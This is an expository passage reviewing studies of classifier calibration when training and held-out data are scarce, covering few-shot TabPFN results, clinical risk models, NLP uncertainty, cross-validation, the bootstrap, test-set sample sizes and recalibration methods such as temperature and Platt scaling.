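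In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained small image networks on nine sizes of training set, from 1 to 5,000 images per class. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. He compared a baseline, an ordinary network, with six methods designed to represent uncertainty better, such as averaging five networks (a deep ensemble) or learning a distribution over some of the weights (variational inference). He ran every combination five times, drawing a new training set each time.

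All but one method had low ECE on the training images at every training set size. Their ECE on the test images was high when the training set was small and fell as it grew. Carrell and colleagues later described this gap between training and test ECE. The exception, a method that derives confidence from the gradient of the loss, was poorly calibrated even on its training images when there were fewer than 250 per class. Deep ensembles and variational inference had the best calibration overall, though no method was best on every measure.

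All the methods became more confident with more training data. Valdenegro-Toro takes this as a sign that their lower confidence when data were scarce reflected a lack of knowledge. Their confidence was probably still too high, since the networks had fitted their few training images. Overconfidence would explain the high test ECE, but ECE can't confirm it because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The study didn't report the Brier score or NLL.

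Networks trained on more images also received more training updates. Each network made 100 passes through its training set in batches of up to 64 images, which meant 100 updates for ten images and about 78,000 for 50,000. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

### Thousands of small tasks

Few-shot experiments give a classifier a handful of examples per class and repeat this over many small tasks. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared nine classifiers on 22,820 such tasks with images, text and audio. Each task had 2, 5 or 10 classes, 5 to 1,000 training examples per class and up to 100 test examples per class. A pretrained encoder, left unchanged, turned each item into a list of numbers, which the classifiers used as features.

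One of the nine was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on simulated data tables. It takes the labelled examples as input and outputs probabilities for new cases without further training. Its pretraining minimized NLL on the simulated tables, so it approximates the Bayesian average over models described in the previous section, with the simulated tables as its prior.

The table gives average results for six of the classifiers on the ten-class tasks, by number of training examples per class.

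| Classifier | ECE, 5–20 | ECE, 50–100 | ECE, 400–1,000 | NLL, 5–20 | NLL, 50–100 | NLL, 400–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.640 | 0.385 | 0.224 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 2.550 | 2.170 | 1.131 |
| Logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.564 | 0.294 |
| Two-layer network | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.543 |
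| Random forest | 0.274 | 0.189 | 0.142 | 1.047 | 0.729 | 0.471 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.325 | 0.115 | 0.036 | 1.019 | 0.533 | 0.297 |

ECE and NLL both improved with more data for all nine classifiers, but they ranked the classifiers differently. With 5 or 20 examples per class, nearest neighbours had the second-lowest ECE and by far the highest NLL. This method uses the five most similar training examples and gives zero probability to any class that isn't among them, so its NLL of 2.550 depends partly on how the software clips those zeros.

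The table also contains evidence of underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfident bins can add no more to the ECE than the classifier's error rate. With 5 or 20 examples per class, the support vector machine had an average error rate of 20.2% and an average ECE of 32.5%, so at least 12 points of its ECE came from underconfidence.

The same check shows that the random forest was underconfident even with 400 or more examples per class, when its error rate was 10.6% and its ECE was 14.2%. Averaging over many trees pulls a forest's probabilities away from 0 and 1. Scarce data therefore generally worsen calibration, but they don't make every kind of classifier overconfident.

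### What averaging over tasks hides

Averaging ECE over thousands of tasks removes the random scatter between them, which makes the result look very precise. But averaging doesn't remove bias, and each task's ECE is too high on average because its test set is small. The mean therefore converges on the expected ECE for a test set of 1,000 cases, which is higher than the true calibration error.

A perfectly calibrated classifier with predictions near 80% would have an expected calibration error of about 0.039 by chance alone, given 1,000 test cases and 15 equal-mass bins. This is only a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins. Still, much of TabPFN's error of 0.047 could be due to chance.

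The chance level also falls as a classifier becomes more confident, because outcomes vary less when the probability is close to 1. With predictions near 95%, it is about 0.021 instead of 0.039. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated at every training size would therefore appear to become better calibrated as more data made it more accurate and confident. This could explain a good part of TabPFN's fall from 0.047 to 0.019, but not the support vector machine's fall from 0.325 to 0.036.

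The average ECE is also a poor guide to any single task. For logistic regression with 5 or 20 examples per class, the mean ECE was 0.089 and the standard deviation was 0.097. ECE can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some tasks had a much higher ECE than average. Someone with one small dataset can't tell in advance whether their task will be one of these.

Pooling predictions from all tasks before computing ECE would lower the chance level, but overconfidence on some tasks could then cancel underconfidence on others.

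The mix of tasks can also change with training size, because small datasets don't have 400 examples per class and so drop out of the later columns in the table. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on fixed groups of datasets and encoders, TabPFN still had a lower ECE and NLL than the strongest alternative in nearly every setting with at least 20 examples per class and at most 96 features.

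### Fine-tuning on little data

Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the classifier on top of it, so it fits many more weights to a small training set than training the classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on one image, one text and one audio dataset, with ten classes and between 5 and 1,000 examples per class. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

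With five examples per class, full fine-tuning did worse than training only a classifier on the unchanged encoder. On a collection of newsgroup posts, full fine-tuning reached 30.1% accuracy, LoRA 40.4% and the classifier on the unchanged encoder 43.5%. Averaged over the three datasets and both fine-tuning methods, the fine-tuned models had an ECE between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on the range of training sizes. Replacing the fine-tuned model's last layer with TabPFN lowered the ECE to 0.07 with 5 or 20 examples per class, 0.04 with 50 or 100, and 0.02 with 400 or more.

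The worst case was extreme underconfidence. Trained on 500 recordings, 50 of each spoken digit, the fully fine-tuned audio model was 98.7% accurate but had an ECE of 0.79. Its average confidence must have been only about 20%, when an even split over ten digits would give 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping. They stopped training based on held-out accuracy, which became high before the model's confidence did. Stopping based on held-out NLL might have avoided the problem, because NLL keeps falling as a model that is already correct becomes more confident.

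On the newsgroup posts, fine-tuning the text encoder worsened calibration when TabPFN was the last layer. ECE was 0.06 to 0.11 with the fine-tuned encoder and 0.03 to 0.06 with the unchanged one. Fine-tuning may separate the training examples more cleanly than new ones, which would give TabPFN a misleadingly easy set of examples.

The comparison somewhat favoured TabPFN because it used all the labelled examples, while a fifth of the fine-tuned models' examples were reserved for determining when to stop training. The text model was a small encoder, so the results may not carry over to the larger language models that developers fine-tune as guard models.

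### Clinical models compared with the true risk

Clinical researchers often have data on a few hundred patients, of whom only a small number had the outcome being predicted. Ebrahim (2026) simulated such data in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, so he knew each patient's true risk, and ECE arising by chance could not distort the results. He registered the analysis plan before the main run.

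The 48 core scenarios covered every combination of four training set sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients), three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four shapes of the relationship between eight predictors and the risk. The study compared three pretrained models for tables (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with five established methods. The reference was FLIC, a penalized logistic regression whose average prediction matches the event rate in the training data.

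One of his measures is the calibration slope, found by regressing the true risk on the log-odds of the prediction. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on the scenario. If the intercept is zero, a slope of 0.74 means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a true risk of about 74%. TabICLv2 was also overconfident, with median slopes of 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 tended to be slightly underconfident, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 across the scenarios with 200 or 500 patients.

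At a 3% event rate, 200 patients include only about six events. With so few events, FLIC's median slope was as low as 0.53, and this was the only part of the core scenarios in which any pretrained model clearly beat it. The main measure was the average distance between each prediction and the true risk of patients with similar predictions. On that measure, Ebrahim classed TabPFN-3.5 as better than FLIC in four of the 48 scenarios and equivalent in the other 44. However, the margins for equivalence were so wide that in 12 scenarios even a forecaster who stated the true risks counted as no better than equivalent to FLIC.

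More data helped FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 but did not guarantee good calibration. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average risk, slope and intercept were all close to ideal, with the slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The table shows how often training sets of 3,000 patients produced such a model.

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
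| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Medical researchers widely use a rule by Riley and colleagues to plan the size of their studies. For these scenarios, the rule gave minimum sizes of 323 to 1,845 patients. It is designed to give an average calibration slope of about 0.9, which is at the edge of the range that counts as weak calibration, so many training sets of the recommended size will produce a model outside that range.

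TabICLv2 has a miscalibration that more data can't fix. Its developers divide its internal scores by 0.9 before turning them into probabilities, which makes every prediction more extreme. As the training set grew, its median calibration slope settled near 0.9 instead of 1. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, its average predicted risk was only about 2.4%. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1.0, the share of weakly calibrated models at a 10% event rate rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

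### Does TabPFN need less data?

Zhang and colleagues found TabPFN clearly better calibrated than the other models they tested, while Ebrahim found it mostly equivalent to a penalized logistic regression. The two studies used different versions of TabPFN, but differences between their comparisons probably explain more of the disagreement.

The disagreement comes partly from which classifiers TabPFN was compared with. With 100 examples per class, TabPFN's ECE was 2.1 to 5.3 times lower than the average of the other eight classifiers, but that average includes the badly calibrated forests and support vector machines. With 400 or more examples per class, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.022, close to TabPFN's 0.019. Temperature scaling also brought the other classifiers' ECE down to about TabPFN's level with 100 or more examples per class, although TabPFN's NLL was still lower.

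The number of features probably also matters. The few-shot tasks often had dozens of features and sometimes only 50 training examples, whereas the core clinical scenarios had eight features and at least 200 patients. Overconfidence in logistic regression grows with the ratio of features to examples, which leaves more room for improvement on the few-shot tasks.

Ebrahim also ran 1,000 random designs with 4 to 30 predictors, and the results support that explanation. Each pretrained model beat FLIC by more than 0.01 on the main measure in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and none lost by that much. At 200 patients, the advantage was larger in the random designs than in the core scenarios, so he treats the random designs as the more general result.

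The number of classes may also matter. On two-class tasks, TabPFN had a lower NLL than the best of the eight other methods slightly less than half the time. A chatbot filter with two classes and few features might therefore do as well with penalized logistic regression. TabPFN looks more promising for a filter that uses dozens of features from a text encoder and has only 500 labelled requests to train on.

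*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for such models, both report calibration averaged over many datasets, without separating the effect of training size. In the first, TabPFN had an ECE of 0.043 and an NLL of 0.329 over 49 datasets, and TabICL had 0.042 and 0.303. *TabTune* lists a lower ECE for TabICL than for TabPFN on all three of its benchmark suites, but a slightly higher Brier score. On one suite, TabICL had an ECE of 0.022 and a Brier score of 0.153, compared with 0.028 and 0.151 for TabPFN.

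The flaw that Ebrahim found in TabICLv2 would be hard to see in such averages. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, its predictions were about 0.013 from the true risk on average, compared with 0.007 for TabPFN-3.5. A difference of 0.006 is easy to miss when chance alone can raise an ECE by several times that amount.

Fine-tuning such models can worsen these scores far more than choosing the wrong model. On the TALENT suite, *TabTune* reports average ECEs for TabICL from 0.022 to 0.077 and Brier scores from 0.153 to 0.235, depending on how the model was adapted. On another suite, TabZilla, the ECEs range from 0.037 to 0.203 and the Brier scores from 0.130 to 0.408.

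### Unfamiliar test cases

More training data may not help if the test cases come from a different population. In an exploratory analysis, Ebrahim trained the models on one group of real patients and tested them on another. When the event rate was similar in both groups, the pattern from the simulations reappeared. For deaths within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's estimated calibration error was 0.024 lower than FLIC's with 200 patients, but only 0.0005 lower with 3,000.

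When the event rate differed between the training and test data, every model was badly wrong at every training size. In one dataset, 80% of the training patients died or became dependent on care, compared with 55% of the test patients. A larger training sample only gives a more precise estimate of the training group's event rate, which is wrong for the test patients.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, found a case in which more training data seemed to make a model's uncertainty less useful. They trained classifiers to identify the purpose of English voice commands, find names in Danish news and label parts of speech in Finnish. They used three training set sizes for each language, ranging from 10,000 to 15,000 commands in English, 1,000 to 4,000 sentences in Danish and 5,000 to 10,000 sentences in Finnish. Some of the eight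 models were LSTMs, an older kind of text network, trained from scratch. The others were versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on a lot of text. Unlike Valdenegro-Toro, they kept the number of training steps the same for every size.

One test of the uncertainty estimates was whether a model was less certain about the words on which it had a higher loss. Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings of words by uncertainty and by loss agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With the largest Danish training set, one BERT model scored 0.56 on news but only 0.25 on tweets, which it had never trained on. A plain LSTM scored 0.50 on news and 0.47 on tweets.

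Larger training sets improved the BERT models' task results and made it easier to tell tweets from news by the models' uncertainty. But on the Danish tweets, uncertainty agreed most closely with loss in the models trained on the least data. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that more fine-tuning makes a pretrained model lose features that would have made it less certain about unfamiliar text.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The Danish test on unfamiliar text had only 109 tweets, and the effect was smaller or absent in the other two languages. The largest English training set was only one and a half times the size of the smallest, so an effect of size would be hard to see. The models' settings were also chosen using the full training sets, which a team with 1,000 sentences couldn't do. τ depends only on the order of the cases, so it can fall while calibration improves.

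### An ECE that hardly changes

Ulmer and colleagues also measured calibration, but their table of results covers only the largest training sets, so it doesn't show how calibration changed with training size. It does show how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. These are the results for the English models on familiar test data. The last two columns describe prediction sets, which are formed by adding a model's classes, most likely first, until their probabilities total at least 95%.

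| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ACE | Average classes in set | Sets with the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 79% | 77.95 | 0.49 | 144 | 100% |
| Bayesian LSTM | 59% | 77.66 | 0.22 | 42 | 88% |
| LSTM ensemble | 81% | 77.11 | 0.09 | 4.3 | 87% |
| Variational BERT | 45% | 77.92 | 0.22 | 115 | 100% |
| DDU BERT | 79% | 77.02 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 82% |

ECE is almost the same for all five models, although their accuracy ranges from 45% to 81%. ECE also varies little among the Danish models (16.4 to 17.2) and among the Finnish ones (6.0 to 6.8), while accuracy ranges from about 20% to about 90%.

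An ECE of 78% is believable for the plain LSTM because it was severely underconfident. Its probabilities were nearly equal across the roughly 150 classes, since it took the 144 most probable classes to reach a total probability of 95%. Its confidence was therefore at most about 6%, but it was right 79% of the time.

For DDU BERT, the reported ECE of 77% is impossible under the definition in the paper's appendix, which compares confidence with accuracy:

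1. Its sets held 1.46 classes on average and at least 95% of the probability, so its average confidence was at least 0.95/1.46, or 65%.
2. A correct prediction misses its outcome by one minus the confidence. These misses add at most 0.35 to the average.
3. A wrong prediction misses by the confidence, which is at most 1. Since 21% of the predictions were wrong, these add at most 0.21.
4. Averaging within bins can only cancel errors, so ECE can't exceed 0.35 + 0.21 = 0.56.

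Ulmer's thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), gives the same values divided by 100, which confirms that the original values are percentages. Its account of the experiment leaves out ACE and doesn't explain why ECE hardly varies.

The LSTM's 0.49 in the ACE column is possible only if it is a percentage, or if the calculation left out small probabilities, as the appendix suggests it may have. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) averages the gaps between probability and frequency over all of the roughly 150 classes, nearly all of which have a probability and a frequency close to zero in any given case. For each class, the average gap can't exceed the average prediction plus the class's frequency. The average predictions add up to 1 over all the classes, and so do the frequencies, so ACE can't exceed 2 divided by the number of classes, or about 0.013.

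DDU BERT was overconfident, even though its ACE of 0.00 would normally suggest perfect calibration. Its prediction sets should have contained the true class at least 95% of the time but did so only 82% of the time. The LSTM's sets always contained the true class, but at 144 classes they were too large to be useful.

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that the BERT models generally had lower calibration errors on every measure. Their Finnish results don't support this. DDU BERT had the lowest ECE of the eight Finnish models but the second-highest ACE. A Bayesian LSTM had the lowest ACE, but it was 27% accurate and needed 16 classes to reach 95%, much like the forecaster who always states the base rate. For Danish and Finnish, they also gave rare labels more weight during training, which distorts probabilities whatever the size of the training set.

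The Brier score or NLL would have made these problems easier to spot, because both have a known value for a forecast that gives every class the same probability. With 150 classes, that forecast has an NLL of ln 150, or about 5.0. An NLL near 5.0 would have shown that the LSTM's probabilities were almost useless, even though its first choice was right 79% of the time.

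## How can probabilities be tested and corrected when held-out data are scarce too?

A team with only 600 labelled requests has to split them between training, recalibration and testing, unless it can safely reuse them. Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, say recalibration needs at least about 1,000 to 2,000 examples, especially with the more flexible methods. A team that sets aside a tenth of its training data for recalibration would therefore need at least 10,000 training examples, plus a separate test set.

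### A single split

The simplest design is to train on one part of the data and test on the rest. The score then applies to the classifier trained on the first part. If the team later retrains on all 600 requests, it will put into use a different classifier that nobody has tested.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how badly splitting data into training and test sets works in small samples. They drew many smaller samples from data on 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. In each sample, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. Ten of the 14 predictors were pure noise. A sample of 200 patients leaves a test set of 60, with about nine deaths. The AUCs from such small test sets varied widely and were lower on average than the 0.815 reached with all the data.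 Part of that shortfall arises because a model trained on 140 patients is worse than one trained on 20,000.

Collins and colleagues advise against random splits in large datasets too, because a model trained on so much data overfits too little for the test to reveal anything new. This argument is convincing for a regression with 14 predictors but not for a neural network that can fit 50,000 labels perfectly. They accept a split when a model takes too much computation to train repeatedly, provided that both parts are very large. They also warn that a team unhappy with its result can keep re-splitting the data until the score improves.

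### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets every example serve for both training and testing. With five folds, the team would:

1. Divide the 600 requests at random into five folds of 120.
2. Train a filter on four folds and use it to predict the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has been left out once.
4. Pool the 600 out-of-fold predictions and score them.

Each prediction comes from a filter that didn't train on that request. For the Brier score and NLL, pooling the predictions gives the same result as averaging the scores of the five folds. As with the few-shot tasks, pooling lowers the chance level of ECE but lets overconfidence in one filter cancel underconfidence in another.

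The team will use none of these five filters, but will normally train a final one on all 600 requests and report the cross-validation score for it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that this score is better understood as an estimate of the average error over many training sets drawn from the same population than as an estimate of the final model's own error. For ordinary linear regression, they prove that once the features are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. In that setting, if the labels happened to produce an unusually bad model, the cross-validation score would not reveal it. The proof doesn't cover classifiers, but earlier researchers had observed a similarly weak relationship more generally.

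The errors in different folds are also correlated. With five folds, any two training sets share three of their four folds, so the filters tend to make similar mistakes. Each request helps to train four filters and to test the fifth. The usual standard error is calculated as if the 600 losses were independent, so it tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring that down to 10%. No formula can fully correct this, because a single run of cross-validation doesn't contain enough information for an unbiased estimate of its variance.

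Cross-validation scores are too optimistic when the team also uses the held-out folds to make choices, such as how strongly to regularize, because the setting with the best score probably owes some of its lead to luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this with two loops. The team sets aside an outer fold, makes every choice by cross-validation within the remaining data, and only then scores the model on the outer fold. The resulting score measures the whole procedure, including the choices. Researchers often skip this step. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* reviewed 308 models and found that 110 used cross-validation, but only 25 of those kept all selection and tuning inside it or avoided the problem by choosing the predictors in advance.

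Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method, which estimates how wide the confidence interval should be. In many of their examples, it brought the interval's coverage close to the intended level.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much better a score looks because the model was tested on its own training data. Collins and colleagues describe the steps:

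1. Train a model on all the data and score it on the same data. This is the apparent score.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and train another model on it in exactly the same way.
3. Score that model on its own sample and on the original data. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times, average the optimism and correct the apparent score by that amount.

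Suppose the filter has an apparent Brier score of 0.08, and the bootstrap models average 0.07 on their own samples and 0.11 on the original data. The optimism is the difference between those averages, 0.04, and adding it to the apparent score gives a corrected score of 0.12. Like cross-validation, bootstrap correction evaluates the training procedure rather than one particular model. In the trauma data, its estimate was closer to the large-sample AUC than the estimate from splitting, and it left every patient available for training.

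The method is less reliable for models that can memorize their training data. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original cases, some of them more than once, so about 63% of the cases in each bootstrap model's second test were also in its training data. If a filter fits every label, its apparent error rate is zero, and each bootstrap model makes mistakes only on the 37% of cases left out of its sample. A filter that misclassifies 12% of new requests would therefore get a corrected error rate of about 4.4%. Cross-validation avoids this problem because it tests each model only on cases that weren't used to train it.

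### The standard error of a mean score

For a fixed classifier and n independent test cases, the standard error of the mean Brier score or NLL is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual losses. If s is 0.25 for the Brier score, the standard error is about 0.018 with 200 cases and 0.0025 with 10,000. A measured score of 0.150 then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.115 to 0.185 with 200 cases and 0.145 to 0.155 with 10,000. An s of 0.25 is realistic, since a calibrated classifier that assigns 80% probability to every prediction has a squared error of 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24.

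This standard error measures only the variation from sampling the test set. It does not include the variation between filters trained on different sets of 500 requests.

NLL can be much noisier because a few confident mistakes may contribute a large share of it. Suppose the filter gives calibrated 80% predictions for 99% of requests, but for the other 1% it gives the true class a probability of only 0.01%. With 200 test cases, the standard errors are:

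| | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confident mistakes | 0.0170 | 0.039 |
| With them | 0.0179 | 0.073 |

The confident mistakes raise the Brier score's standard error by 5% and NLL's by 85%. About 13% of such tests would contain none of these mistakes. The measured NLL would then be around 0.50 when the true value is 0.59. The estimated standard error would also be too small, so the interval would often miss the true value. An evaluator with few test cases should look at the largest individual losses before trusting an interval for NLL.

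### Average prediction, intercept and slope

A full calibration curve requires estimating the observed frequency at every predicted probability. Evaluators with little test data can get more reliable answers by estimating only one or two numbers.

The simplest check compares the average prediction with the share of positive cases. With 200 cases and predictions near 80%, the difference for a calibrated filter has a standard error of √(0.16/200), or 2.8 percentage points. Chance alone would give the same filter an average ECE of 8.7 points with 15 bins. The difference also shows whether the filter overstates or understates the risk, but it can't detect errors that cancel, so the filter in the ten-case example passes the check.

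The calibration slope catches such errors. To find it, evaluators fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions:

ln[P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)] = a + b ln[p̂/(1 − p̂)]

A calibrated filter has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. In the ten cases, the slope is 0.59, so the predictions are too extreme, and the intercept is 0.09. In the balancing experiments described earlier, the intercept was estimated with the slope fixed at 1. Estimated that way, the intercept for the ten cases is exactly 0, because the predictions are right on average.

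Two numbers can't describe every kind of miscalibration. A filter might be overconfident around 60% and underconfident around 90% and still have a slope near 1. On a tiny test set, every harmful request may also have a higher prediction than every harmless one. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, for the same reason that weights grow without limit on separable training data.

### How many test cases clinical researchers recommend

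Medical researchers have worked out in detail how much data these measures need. An old rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who didn't, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can give imprecise results, particularly for calibration, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread.

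Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore calculate the sample size separately for each model. Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assume that 43% will, that the model is well calibrated with an AUC of 0.77, and that its predictions are spread out as in an earlier study. The required numbers of patients depend on the measure:

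- 347 for an AUC with a 95% interval 0.1 wide
- 423 for a ratio of observed to expected events with an interval 0.22 wide
- 949 for a calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide
- 2,137 for a calibration slope with an interval 0.2 wide

Estimating the slope requires more than twice as many patients as estimating the other two measures. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 200 patients the interval for the slope would be about 0.65 wide. An estimated slope of 0.9 would then be compatible with serious overconfidence and with underconfidence.

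Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 validation studies of each size, using a perfectly calibrated model, and drew a calibration curve for each study. The table shows how far apart the curves were across most levels of predicted risk.

| Patients | Events | Spread in observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

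They consider 949 patients a sensible target, since going to 2,137 narrows the spread of the curves only a little. With 100 patients, the curves were nearly useless, ranging from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%.

These numbers don't carry over directly to other problems. If the predictions were less spread out, estimating the slope would take more than 949 patients. Rare events raise the requirement much further. The logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected events has a standard error of about √[(1 − q)/(nq)], where q is the base rate. If 1% of requests were harmful, testing the chatbot filter would take about 31,600 requests, 316 of them harmful, to match the relative precision that 423 covid-19 patients provide. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives simpler sample-size formulas for the slope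 and intercept, which assume that the log-odds of the predictions are normally distributed.

### What each recalibration method has to fit

Recalibration methods overfit in the same way as classifiers do, and the risk grows with the number of quantities they estimate from the calibration set. With σ for the logistic curve and σ⁻¹(p) for the log-odds of p, the common methods for two classes are:

| Method | New probability | Quantities to fit |
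|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(σ⁻¹(p)/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a + bσ⁻¹(p)) | 2 |
| Histogram binning | Observed frequency in the bin | One per bin |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing step function | Depends on the data |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit their parameters by minimizing NLL on the calibration set. John Platt designed his method for the raw scores of support vector machines, but when applied to log-odds it is the same regression that gives the calibration intercept and slope. In the ten-case example, Platt scaling changes 90% and 30% to exactly 80% and 40%. Temperature scaling changes them to 79% and 37%, with a best temperature of about 1.66. Temperature scaling always leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a filter whose log-odds are all too high, as happens after training on balanced classes. Platt scaling can lower them all by adjusting its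 intercept.

Fitting d quantities on n cases adds about d/(2n) to the expected NLL, by the approximation given earlier. With 100 calibration cases, that is 0.005 for temperature scaling, 0.010 for Platt scaling and 0.050 for histogram binning with ten bins. Perfect recalibration in the ten-case example would lower NLL by 0.033, so the two simpler methods would help on average, while binning would raise NLL on average until the calibration set reached about 150 cases. The approximation also underestimates the harm from binning, because a bin with no positive cases gives a probability of zero, which can make NLL infinite.

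Isotonic regression has the same weakness. It sorts the calibration cases by prediction, starts with their labels as the fitted values, and averages neighbouring values wherever they would otherwise decrease. Suppose six requests, sorted from the lowest prediction to the highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the middle two are out of order, so the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The function therefore gives some requests a 0% probability of being harmful and others 100%, based on only two requests at each end. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) accordingly recommends Platt scaling when calibration data are scarce and isotonic regression when they are plentiful.

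A single temperature can work well even for very large models. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) alternated ordinary training steps with steps that adjusted one temperature on a small held-out set. This kept the test NLL from rising, without early stopping, even when the model was orders of magnitude larger than its training set.

With k classes, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling fits 2k, and matrix scaling fits k(k + 1), which is 10,100 for a hundred classes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, tested these methods on five networks trained on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.13 to 0.96, while matrix scaling without regularization raised it by 8 to 38. Their own version first applies temperature scaling, then penalizes any departure from it, less strongly as the calibration set grows. It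 lowered the NLL of all five networks by more than temperature scaling did.

They also grouped their tabular datasets by the number of calibration cases. On 104 two-class datasets, methods with one, two and three parameters did about equally well when the calibration set was small, but the three-parameter method began to outperform the others as the set grew. On 65 datasets with more classes, the results of unregularized matrix scaling varied widely with calibration set size, while the regularized version had the best average rank at every size.

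### A large comparison of recalibration methods

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained classifier with a dataset. Most datasets were tables and the rest were images. They judged each method by its post-hoc improvement, which is the test score before recalibration minus the score after it. Recalibration can't reduce refinement error, so any true improvement in a proper score must come from better calibration. The measure also penalizes methods that merge predictions that were usefully different.

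The table gives the average improvements from recalibration across 832 experiments with two classes and conventional models for tabular data. Negative values mean that the score got worse.

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (on log-odds) | 0.0030 | 0.011 | 0.0075 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.013 | 0.0067 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | −0.162 | 0.0181 |
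| Histogram binning, equal-width | 0.0008 | −0.104 | 0.0213 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −0.0044 | −0.125 | 0.0244 |

Equal-mass histogram binning had the best ECE of all 20 entries in this comparison but the worst Brier score. Smooth methods generally did better than those that produce step functions. Platt scaling and two related three-parameter methods, quadratic scaling and beta calibration, did best across the two-class benchmarks. A smooth curve with a penalty on its roughness came fourth, so flexible methods can compete if they are constrained.

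The contrast was largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Applying equal-mass histogram binning to each class separately cut accuracy by 74 percentage points but still improved top-class ECE by 0.028.

The gains on tabular data were small. The 95% interval for Platt scaling's average Brier improvement is about −0.001 to 0.007, and no method consistently beat the uncorrected predictions. On 13 two-class image experiments, where the original networks were badly calibrated, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.034. A team with very few calibration cases and a reasonably calibrated filter may therefore do best to leave it unchanged. *CalArena* doesn't report results by calibration-set size, so its results don't show how few cases are too few to justify recalibrating.

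### Recalibrating without giving up training data

Out-of-fold predictions can also serve as calibration data. In its tabular experiments, *Structured Matrix Scaling* fitted the recalibration functions to pooled predictions from eight-fold cross-validation, so it needed no separate calibration set. Random forests can provide calibration data with less computation than cross-validation. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, so developers can predict every case using only the trees that were not trained on it.

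Alasalmi and colleagues repeatedly split their data at random to generate as many pairs of predictions and labels as they wanted. They tested this on small real datasets and on an artificial one with 100 cases per class, where they knew the true probabilities. The method helped random forests and naive Bayes classifiers most. But repetition adds no new labels, so a flexible function can overfit ten thousand pairs generated from only 200 requests.

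The filters that produce the out-of-fold predictions train on less data than the final filter, so they are likely to be somewhat more overconfident. A function fitted to their predictions may therefore correct the final filter too much. More folds reduce this small mismatch but require more training runs.

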